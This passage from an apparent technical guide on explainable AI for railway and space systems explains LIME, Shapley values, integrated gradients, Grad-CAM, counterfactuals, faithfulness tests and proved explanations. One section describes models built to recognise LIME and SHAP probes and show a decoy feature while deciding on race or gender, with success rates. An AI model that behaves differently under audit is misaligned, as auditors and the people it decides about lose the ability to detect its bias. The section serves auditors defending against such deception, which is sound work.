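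The developer can still choose among networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measured how well people could tell where a feature inside a vision network responds and what it represents. Across six networks and more than 15,000 responses, people's success was unrelated to the networks' task performance. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared heat maps from 11 networks with the true outlines of the objects and found that smaller networks often did as well as larger ones or better. A heat map that fits the outline shows what a person hopes to see, but the network may have used something else. Even so, if two candidate detectors perform equally well, the developer can compare their explanations before choosing one without giving up performance.

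### What the main methods need

ISO/IEC distinguishes local explanations, which describe how a model reached a single output, from global ones, which describe how the model typically works. The five methods below are local, but a developer can combine many local explanations into a global picture. The choice of method also depends on the audience. McDermid and colleagues suggest Shapley values and counterfactuals for an accident investigator looking at one output, and readable models and counterfactuals for an expert deciding whether to act on advice.

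The computing requirements of the four attribution methods in the table come from Sarpong and Commey's survey of the methods' mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Cost of one explanation | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Permission to run the model | Weights for a few parts of the input | Often thousands of model runs | Tables, text, images |
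| Shapley values | Permission to run the model, and values to stand in for missing features | Each feature's share of the output | 2ⁿ runs for *n* features; fewer with sampling | Tables with meaningful features |
| Integrated gradients | Access to the model's gradients, and a baseline input | Each input value's share of the output | Typically 20 to 300 passes through the model | Images, sensor readings |
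| Grad-CAM | Access to a layer inside the network | A coarse heat map | One pass forward and one back | Images |
| Counterfactuals | Permission to run the model, and a measure of similarity | A similar input with a different output | A search of varying length | Tables, time series |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near a single input. Suppose the train detector has reported an obstacle in an image. LIME then works as follows:

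1. The software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes several thousand copies of the image and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The detector's network scores every copy.
4. The software gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It picks a small number of patches and fits a linear model to the scores, minimising the sum of weight × (network's score − linear model's score)².

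The explanation is the short list of patches with their coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the patch raised the score for "obstacle".

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain each output with LIME. This took less than three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for an image network. Hardware has improved since 2016, but a train's onboard computer that processes ten images a second would still need more than eight minutes for 5,000 copies. LIME is therefore too slow for the driver to use, but developers and investigators can use it.

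An explanation method can show developers a flaw that they would have no reason to suspect from a model's accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME, an explanation method, showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

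LIME can only find the effects of the parts it switches off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no single patch is responsible for the label. Similarly, if the train detector misses people whenever the whole scene is dark, a list of patches won't reveal that darkness is the cause.

The results also depend on the random copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. An easy precaution is to run LIME several times with different random copies and report how often each patch appears in the list.

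*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares three models that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. The models' predictions correlated above 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated below 0.26. The study concludes that the models used completely different parts of the scans. That may well be true, but instability in LIME would also lower the correlation between explanations. Anyone repeating the comparison should first check how closely two LIME runs on the *same* model agree.

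If equally accurate models rely on different things, retraining could change the explanation without changing the accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a faithful post hoc explanation can be arbitrary. Explanations of one version of the train detector's network are therefore no evidence about the next.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. To explain a model, the features take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the winnings. The calculation starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time and notes how much each one changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

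φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature *i*.

Suppose the bearing model reports a 0.70 probability of failure for a bearing with high vibration (V), high temperature (T) and high load (L). To treat a feature as unknown, the software replaces its reading with a normal value. Running the model on all eight combinations gives these outputs:

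| Known features | None | V | T | L | V, T | V, L | T, L | V, T, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Three features can be revealed in six orders. In the order V, T, L, for example, vibration raises the output from 0.10 to 0.40, temperature raises it to 0.50 and load raises it to 0.70.

| Order | Change from V | Change from T | Change from L |
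|---|---|---|---|
| V, T, L | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| V, L, T | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T, V, L | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| T, L, V | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| L, V, T | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| L, T, V | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.333** | **0.183** | **0.083** |

The three averages add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 and the starting output of 0.10. They don't show that load changes the output only if vibration is already known. An engineer who sees only "load: 0.083" would take load for a minor factor, when it makes a vibrating bearing look considerably worse.

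Four properties together uniquely determine the Shapley value: the features' shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable features get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) treats every explanation as a model, which places six existing explanation methods in one family. It shows that uniqueness results from game theory apply to the whole family and proposes SHAP values as the common measure. However, the shares are unique only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be "unknown".

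The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, therefore runs the model on only a sample of the combinations and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. It weights the combinations so that using all of them would give the exact Shapley values. TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees, and would be the natural choice if the bearing model consisted of several hundred trees. For signals that change over time, Kotowski and colleagues developed ShapTS, which divides a signal into time windows and treats each window as a feature.

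### When vibration and temperature rise together

The calculation fed the model a high vibration reading with a normal temperature, but in a real bearing the two tend to rise together. If they always did, four of the eight outputs (V, T, VL and TL) would come from readings that no bearing produces. The training data would contain nothing like those readings, so training would not have determined the model's outputs for them.

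Retraining could change those four outputs without changing any prediction in service. If the new model gave 0.30 for V, 0.40 for T, 0.30 for VL and 0.50 for TL, vibration and temperature would swap attributions, and temperature would appear to be the main reason for the warning.

One alternative is to fill in unknown readings with values that fit the known ones, such as a high temperature when vibration is high. V and T alone then each give 0.50, the same as VT, while VL and TL each give 0.70. If load is independent of the other two, the attributions become 0.233 for vibration, 0.233 for temperature and 0.133 for load. This avoids impossible readings, but temperature's attribution now reflects its association with vibration. It would equal vibration's even if the model did not use temperature.

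Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend filling in readings independently for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer values that fit together, at least in risk management, because the independent version tests the model where no data exist. In practice, the choice depends on the question. An assessor who wants to know which inputs the model uses needs the independent version, and should discount the impossible combinations, while an engineer who wants to know which readings are informative needs the version whose values fit together. The developer has to state which version the software computed.

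A simpler solution for the bearing is to treat vibration and temperature as one feature. Only four outputs are then needed (none, VT, L and VTL), all from possible readings. The pair gets 0.50 and load gets 0.10. The engineer loses the split between vibration and temperature, but the data could not have supported it.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues raise the same problem with a 2021 SHAP analysis by Lee and colleagues, which explains a model that predicts whether passengers will choose an express or a local train. They expect the model's nine features to be correlated and warn that, if so, the explanation probably misrepresents how the model makes its predictions.

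### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. It is quick to compute but can be misleading if the output has already levelled off. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x increases from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient there would make the input seem almost irrelevant.

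Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the train detector, the developer picks a baseline image, and the software blends it into the camera image in 20 to 300 steps. The software computes the gradient for each pixel at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values to get the pixel's score. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images, apart from a small error due to the limited number of steps.

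The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the whole score to the second input. Both results are correct, but they measure the change in the model's output from different baselines.

A black image is a common baseline, but a poor one for the train. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel, so if the network recognises a person by their black coat, the coat's pixels still score zero. An image of the same stretch of track when empty would be better, because the scores would then show what distinguishes this image from a clear line. However, the blended images would contain half-transparent people, which have probably never appeared in the network's training data.

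### Grad-CAM

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that they scan an image for learned patterns and record where each one occurs. The record for one pattern is a grid of numbers called a feature map. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, A₁, A₂ and so on. For each map, it averages the gradient of the chosen label's score over the grid, which gives a weight αₖ. It then combines the maps:

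heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The software enlarges the result to the size of the image. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues show such a heat map for an image that a network correctly labelled as a train. The map highlights the bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. They also report that railways already use local explanations for models that read trackside signals and find wheel defects.

Grad-CAM is the most plausible of the five methods for use while the train is moving, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. However, its heatmap is blurry. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the image, and a person far down the line occupies much less than that. Averaging the gradients also discards information about position. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that omits the averaging for this reason.

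The formula sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the chosen label. An investigator asking why the detector missed a person needs that evidence, and should also produce a heat map for "clear". Comparing the maps for the two labels is a useful test in any case. Rudin shows heat maps of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute", so a report that included only the first map would have looked convincing.

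### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output for an input x is a similar input, x*, for which the model gives a different output. The software searches for the x* closest to x for which the model gives the desired output.

Suppose the bearing model triggers a warning at 0.60 or above. With a normal load and the other two readings unchanged, the output would be 0.50 and there would be no warning. Load had by far the smallest Shapley value, yet it is the only one of the three that the railway can change directly. Counterfactuals appeal to operators mainly because they can show the effect of a change the operator is able to make. Reducing the load would cancel the warning, but an engineer would have to judge whether it would also save the bearing, because the counterfactual describes only the model.

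A normal temperature would also cancel the warning, but if temperature always follows vibration, this counterfactual describes a state the bearing cannot be in. The search therefore needs a distance measure that accounts for which states are possible, and McDermid and colleagues describe the choice of measure as an open research question. Rudin adds that the smallest calculated change may not be the easiest for the person concerned to make.

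Counterfactuals suit camera images less well. The smallest change that alters the train detector's output is often noise too faint to see. Such an adversarial example is useful for security testing but doesn't explain the output to a driver. Developers can restrict the search to realistic images by generating them with a second model, but then they have to justify that model as well.

### Explaining anomalies in satellite telemetry

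In a project at the European Space Agency's operations centre, Kotowski and colleagues built two of these methods into a working service. Satellites send back a stream of measurements, called telemetry, and a model flags unusual patterns in it. The service explains these flags, using LIME to rank the measurements that contributed to a flag and a counterfactual method called CoMTE to show what a normal signal would have looked like.

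The service doesn't need access to the inside of the model. It sends inputs to the model through a standard interface and reads the outputs, so the agency can attach it to any anomaly detector that supports the interface. It produces an interactive report for people and a data file for other software. Kotowski and colleagues designed the report in workshops with expert users, and the level of detail depends on the reader:

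- **Spacecraft operations managers** get a short account of the anomaly and its likely cause, so that they can decide quickly.
- **Spacecraft operations engineers** can also see the ranked list of measurements and the comparison with a normal signal, to help them diagnose the fault.
- **AI engineers** use the service to investigate false alarms and improve the model.

This is a sensible division, and a railway could copy it for the bearing model with few changes. However, the evidence that it works is limited. Kotowski and colleagues tested the service with one baseline detector on a public dataset of controlled anomalies, and operations engineers reviewed the results. Expert review can catch explanations that make no sense, but it doesn't measure whether the service helps the engineers diagnose faults better.

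Kotowski and colleagues describe the available methods as immature and say that few work on every type of model. AI is not yet widely used in space operations, so they had to construct realistic scenarios for some uses and had no real cases for calibrating a related check for poisoned training data. Their software gives operators additional information and is not meant to replace them. When the paper was published in 2025, the team had tested the software in the operations centre's computing environment and was still integrating it into the agency's AI platform.

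### Highlighting the sources of a language model's answer

The same project built a tool for language models that summarise mission reports or answer questions about them. For each point in an answer, the tool highlights the passages in the source documents that most influenced it (three by default) and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The user can then compare the passages with the answer.

The tool computes the scores in two ways. One uses the model's attention weights, numbers that determine how much the model uses each word when processing the others. The other, feature ablation, removes a passage and measures how much the output changes. Ablation is easier to defend because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same output, so the weights are weak evidence of what the model relied on. But ablation takes longer, since the model has to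 run again for every passage removed, and Kotowski and colleagues list long computing times among the tool's limits.

In one example, the answer gives the Earth's place in the solar system, mentions its magnetic field and adds that no other planet is known to have life. The two highest-scoring passages support these statements. The third, with a score of 0.40, is about how much of the Earth's surface is covered by water, which the answer doesn't mention. A user should read a highlighted passage before treating it as support.

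### Software libraries

Developers rarely need to program these methods themselves. The table lists widely used open-source libraries.

| Library | What it covers | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | The original method | Tables, text and images, with any model |
| SHAP | KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and faster approximations for neural networks | Mostly tables |
| Captum | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, feature ablation and others | Networks built with PyTorch |
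| Xplique | Many attribution methods behind one interface, including SHAP and Grad-CAM | Mostly image networks |
| Inseq | Attribution for models that generate text | Language models |
| CORELS | Short lists of rules | Readable models for tables |

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), a collection of examples published by the European Defence Agency, describes a commercial toolkit called safeAI-kit from the German company IABG. The toolkit evaluates a model's data, performance, robustness, uncertainty and explainability, mostly without access to the model's internals. The description doesn't name an explanation method, so a buyer would have to ask which one it uses.

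A library's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. TreeSHAP, for instance, can either fill in unknown features independently or follow the patterns in the training data, and the two settings give different attributions whenever features are correlated. A developer who accepts the default makes this choice without noticing. For a safety case, the developer should record the library's version and settings, the baseline or background data and, for methods that sample, the random seed, so that an assessor can reproduce the explanation. The developer should also check that somebody still maintains the library, because a railway component may stay in service for decades.

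## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

EASA requires explanations to be valid but gives no way to show that they are. In one sense, an explanation is valid if it matches what the model computes. This property is called faithfulness, and nobody can measure it directly on the train detector because there is no correct heat map to compare with. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that a post hoc explanation may deviate from the model, and that probing is generally the only way to find out where. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that attribution maps can create a false sense of understanding unless somebody checks their faithfulness and stability.

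Engineers have five practical tests for whether an explanation is true of the model. Any of them can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation that passes all five may still be wrong.

### Repeat the explanation with slightly different inputs

The developer takes an image in which the detector found an obstacle, adds some faint noise and computes the heat map again. If the network's output hardly changes but the highlighted area jumps from a person to a signal mast, the heat map is no use to an investigator. A common measure is max-sensitivity:

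max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ for any change δ up to a stated size

Here E(x) is the explanation for input x. In practice the software tries a sample of changes and reports the largest difference it finds.

A test that uses random noise won't find the worst cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how Dombrowski and colleagues could change saliency maps at will by altering images imperceptibly. If the developer is worried about deliberate manipulation, the test has to search for harmful changes.

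Passing a stability test shows that the explanation isn't an accident of one image, but not that it has anything to do with the network. A program that always highlighted the centre of the image would get a perfect score. A failure can be ambiguous if the input is close to the point where the label flips, because the network's own calculation may have changed, and then the explanation should change too. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of stability and at least one of faithfulness.

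### Randomise the model's weights

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputing the heat map at each stage. The paper applies the test to a large photograph classifier and to smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.

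Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did the same. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training data, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. A heat map that neatly traces a person on the track may therefore show little more than the edges in the image.

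With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had become random. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image shows through whatever the network does. However, the signed scores, whose signs show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, lost all rank correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. Developers should compare these signed scores and not rely on looking at the maps.

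In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned what a zero looks like. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label.

Two papers weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. It used images containing both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the weights are randomised. Before rejecting a method that fails, the developer should therefore investigate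 it further and rerun the test on images with several objects.

The test itself is still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects, which are more like the train's camera system, and Sarpong and Commey's 2026 checklist includes it. In their view, a method that is largely insensitive to the weights should not by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning. Passing the test shows that a method is not merely detecting edges, but not that its map depends on the weights in the right way. A map of meaningless dots that changed with the weights would also pass.

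### Remove the features that supposedly matter

In a deletion test, the software removes the input's features in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts with all the features removed and puts them back in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the model's output.

For example, the Shapley values from the previous section's model of a bearing with high vibration (V), temperature (T) and load (L) ranked vibration first, temperature second and load third. "Removing" a feature means setting it to its normal value.

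| Order of removal | Nothing removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley ranking (V, T, L) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average over all orders | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Reverse ranking (L, T, V) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Removing readings in the order of the Shapley ranking lowers the output as fast as any order can, so the ranking passes the test. But the output of 0.30 is for a high temperature with normal vibration, a combination no real bearing has if the two always rise together. The ranking for the retrained model, which puts temperature first, also passes. Removing temperature and then vibration takes that model's output from 0.70 to 0.30 to 0.10. Each explanation is faithful to its model, yet the models differ only on combinations of readings that never occur. The railway therefore can't use the test to determine which of the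 two readings causes the warnings.

The problem is worse with images. If the software covers a person with grey pixels, the detector's output may fall because the person is gone or because the network has never processed a grey patch. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on what replaced the removed pixels, and calls the deletion and insertion scores unreliable in their current state.

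One remedy, ROAR, is to remove the pixels from the training images too and retrain the network, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) summarises the 2019 result, in which many popular methods did no better than a random ranking and their order varied between datasets. The retrained network is not the one the railway will install, so ROAR is better suited to comparing methods than to checking a particular detector.

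Researchers still use deletion and insertion because no alternative is clearly better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark with nine measures, replaces removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) checks how much the scores change with other replacements. It also proposes choosing the explanation that optimises these scores. A developer who does that will need a different test as evidence, because the explanation was chosen to score well on these.

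An attribution method can also do well on average and still explain some individual outputs badly. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), removing inputs in the order of their attributions changed the forecasts much faster than removing them at random. The average advantage over 30 sales series was between 0.216 and 0.263 in five repetitions, far more than chance would produce. But the standard deviation between series was about 0.24, as large as the average. If the advantages were normally distributed, the ranking would have done worse than random for roughly one series in six. An accident investigator studying why a detector missed a person therefore needs the test result for that image.

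### Compare several methods

If LIME and integrated gradients both highlight the person's legs, this seems more convincing than either result alone, but the methods often disagree. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* reports that Krishna and colleagues found frequent contradictions between LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on four real-world datasets. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that practitioners have no reliable way to settle such disagreements. It also finds that models of different types can make the same predictions but get different SHAP values, so the comparison has to use the same model throughout.

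Two methods can contradict each other even when both work correctly. *GRANITE* (2026) gives two main sources of disagreement, and the bearing model has both. The first is interaction. Load matters only when vibration is high, and methods divide the joint effect differently. The second is correlation. The attribution for temperature depends on whether the method fills in missing readings independently. The developer should first check whether the methods used the same baseline and treated missing features the same way. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues want developers to track and verify these mathematical assumptions wherever safety or regulation requires an explanation.

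*XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. It treats agreement among them as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. This seems right, but the three methods aren't independent. KernelSHAP and LIME both run the model on altered inputs, so both go wrong if the model behaves oddly on them. Agreement between LIME and a gradient method would be stronger evidence.

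### When the model is built to deceive

Slack and colleagues showed how badly this shared weakness can mislead an auditor. They built models that could distinguish real data from the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use. The models made decisions purely on race or gender when given real data, but used a harmless decoy feature when given altered inputs.

The tests used data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the decoy first for every held-out case in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. With SHAP, the deception moved the top rank away from race or gender in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. When the decoy consisted of two features, the deception succeeded less often against SHAP, in 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities.

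Comparing LIME's explanations with SHAP's would have caught some of these models, because those built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. Ordinary testing might have caught the models that deceived SHAP, because their answers on real data matched those of the openly biased models in only 75% to 91% of cases. The models that deceived LIME matched in every case.

Newer explainers are said to resist the attack. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the attack and reports that its method is immune to certain versions, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence. These explainers were designed against a known attack, and the next attacker will know how they work. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fair-looking explanations can conceal a biased model, even when the public can observe its predictions, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations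 and does not inspect the model directly.

A supplier of train detectors might want to hide that its network relies on something specific to the test track. If an assessor can't rule out dishonesty, heat maps supplied through a closed interface are poor evidence. The assessor should ask for the weights and the training data.

### Plant a known fault

Developers often want an explanation to reveal a fault they don't know about, such as a detector that has learned to recognise a marker post beside the track instead of the obstacle. They can test whether an explanation method can do this by creating a similar fault themselves.

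Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on this artefact, they added it to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the marked class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for all three artefacts.

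They then compared heat maps on a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Four attribution methods gave these results for the tag:

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag: match with a map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, image with tag: match with the same map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
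| Images without tag: similarity between the faulty and the normal network's maps | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The top row suggests the maps can help someone who already suspects the tag and looks at images that contain it. In the middle row, the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, which is a serious false-alarm problem. For dogs, the highlighting was almost as strong as in the faulty network. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

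The bottom row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has no images containing it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown fault. In their user study, no method led participants who hadn't been warned in advance to reject the faulty models conclusively. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanations may be effective. The figures are consistent with that view, because every method except Guided Backpropagation scored 0.42 or less, so the maps of the two networks did differ. But engineers normally have no fault-free version of their network to compare it with.

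For the train, developers could paste an orange marker into every obstacle image in a copy of the training data, retrain the network and check whether the heat maps highlight the marker. They should also run the original network on images with the marker to measure false alarms. If the method passes, it can expose a small, visible shortcut to someone who knows where to look. Passing is little evidence that it can expose diffuse faults, such as a detector that fails whenever the whole scene is dark.

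The count that confirmed the planted fault is also useful on its own. If developers suspect that the real detector relies on marker posts, they can check without a heat map by pasting posts into images of clear track and counting how many labels change.

### What mathematics rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also favour such direct queries, because they proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be worthless for this kind of question. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy what they call completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

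The theorem also makes three assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in some interval around its present value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to reproduce a wide variety of functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are.

Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attributions can do better in the worst case than random guessing at determining whether a slight increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. The same limit applies to determining whether small changes in the feature from its present value affect the output at all.

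An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how the output would change if the feature changed. Suppose a bearing model uses only vibration, and outputs 0.10 for a normal reading and 0.70 for the present one. Completeness requires vibration's attribution to be the difference, 0.60. It is 0.60 whether the output is still rising with vibration or has already peaked at 0.90 and is falling, in which case more vibration would cancel the warning.

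The theorem doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network, and it doesn't apply to linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to worst-case functions that training rarely produces. To find out what happens when vibration rises by 5%, the developer should run the model with vibration 5% higher.

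*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked by computer in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it decides which of any two features matters more. If one good model relies more on vibration and another more on temperature, a complete ranking that is faithful to both has to change between them, so it can't be stable. Reporting a tie avoids this conflict by giving up completeness, and treating vibration and temperature as a single feature has the same effect.

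### Explanations with a proof

Some researchers have responded to these failures by giving up scores altogether. They search for a set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features do, and have a solver prove it. This is called an abductive explanation. For an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if

every allowed input x′ that has the same values as x for all features in S also gets the same label as x

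A sufficient set of features is minimal if leaving out any single feature makes it insufficient. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the basic way to find a minimal set. The method starts with all the features fixed, tries releasing them one at a time, and keeps a feature fixed only if releasing it could change the label.

Suppose the railway lowers the threshold for a bearing warning from 0.60 to 0.45, and each reading can be either normal or at its present high value. The bearing with all three readings high has an output of 0.70, so it gets a warning. The search goes as follows:

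1. **Release load.** With vibration and temperature fixed, the output is 0.50 or 0.70. The warning stays, so load is free.
2. **Release temperature as well.** With only vibration fixed, the output can fall to 0.40. The warning could disappear, so temperature stays fixed.
3. **Release vibration instead.** With only temperature fixed, the output can fall to 0.30, so vibration stays fixed too.

The explanation is {vibration, temperature}. If the search had released temperature first, it would have found {vibration, load}, which is just as valid. Vibration is in both sets because no warning is possible without it. Load can take temperature's place even though it had by far the smallest Shapley value. At the old threshold of 0.60, all three features would have been necessary, so the explanation would have been the whole input.

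Real readings vary continuously, so a solver also has to cover every value in between. It may consider impossible combinations, such as a high temperature with normal vibration, but this does less harm here than with Shapley values. A set that guarantees the warning for all combinations also guarantees it for the possible ones, so at worst the set is larger than necessary.

For images, "whatever the others do" covers only the slight changes that the solver allows in the free pixels. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Airbus, allowed changes of 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. If a proof leaves the background of a train image free, slight changes there can't alter the label, but a different background still might. If no slight change anywhere can alter the label, the explanation is an empty set, so a very robust network may get no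 explanation.

The other limit is computing time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how long their algorithm takes to explain the label of one handwritten digit:

| Network | Non-linear units | Parameters | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 20 | 31,000 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 units | 100 | 157,000 | 48 seconds |
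| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | about 218,000 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | about 17 million | 74 minutes |

The times for the convolutional networks depend on a more lenient definition, under which the solver marks a pixel as unknown and moves on if it reaches no answer within a minute. For the largest network, the explanation covered on average 457 of the image's 784 pixels, of which the solver had found a change of label for 207 and left about 249 unknown. Under the standard definition, explanations for the same network took about four hours per digit and more than seven hours per small colour photograph. De Palma and colleagues used only networks built from one simple type of unit, and the convolutional ones had all been trained for robustness, which makes proofs easier.

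*FAME* is faster because it replaces most of the exact calculation with cautious estimates, which may keep a pixel that doesn't matter but never drop one that does. For a traffic-sign network, it found a set of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while an earlier method needed 185 seconds to find 338. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on small photographs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead reuses what the solver learned from one query in the next.

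The photographs in these experiments measure 32 by 32 pixels. A two-megapixel camera image has about 2,000 times as many pixels, and the basic search needs a separate proof attempt for each one, so this kind of explanation is not feasible for the train's detector. The bearing model has only three inputs. If it is a decision tree, a solver can quickly find a proved explanation, and the developer can attach one to every warning.

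## Testing whether explanations help the people who rely on them

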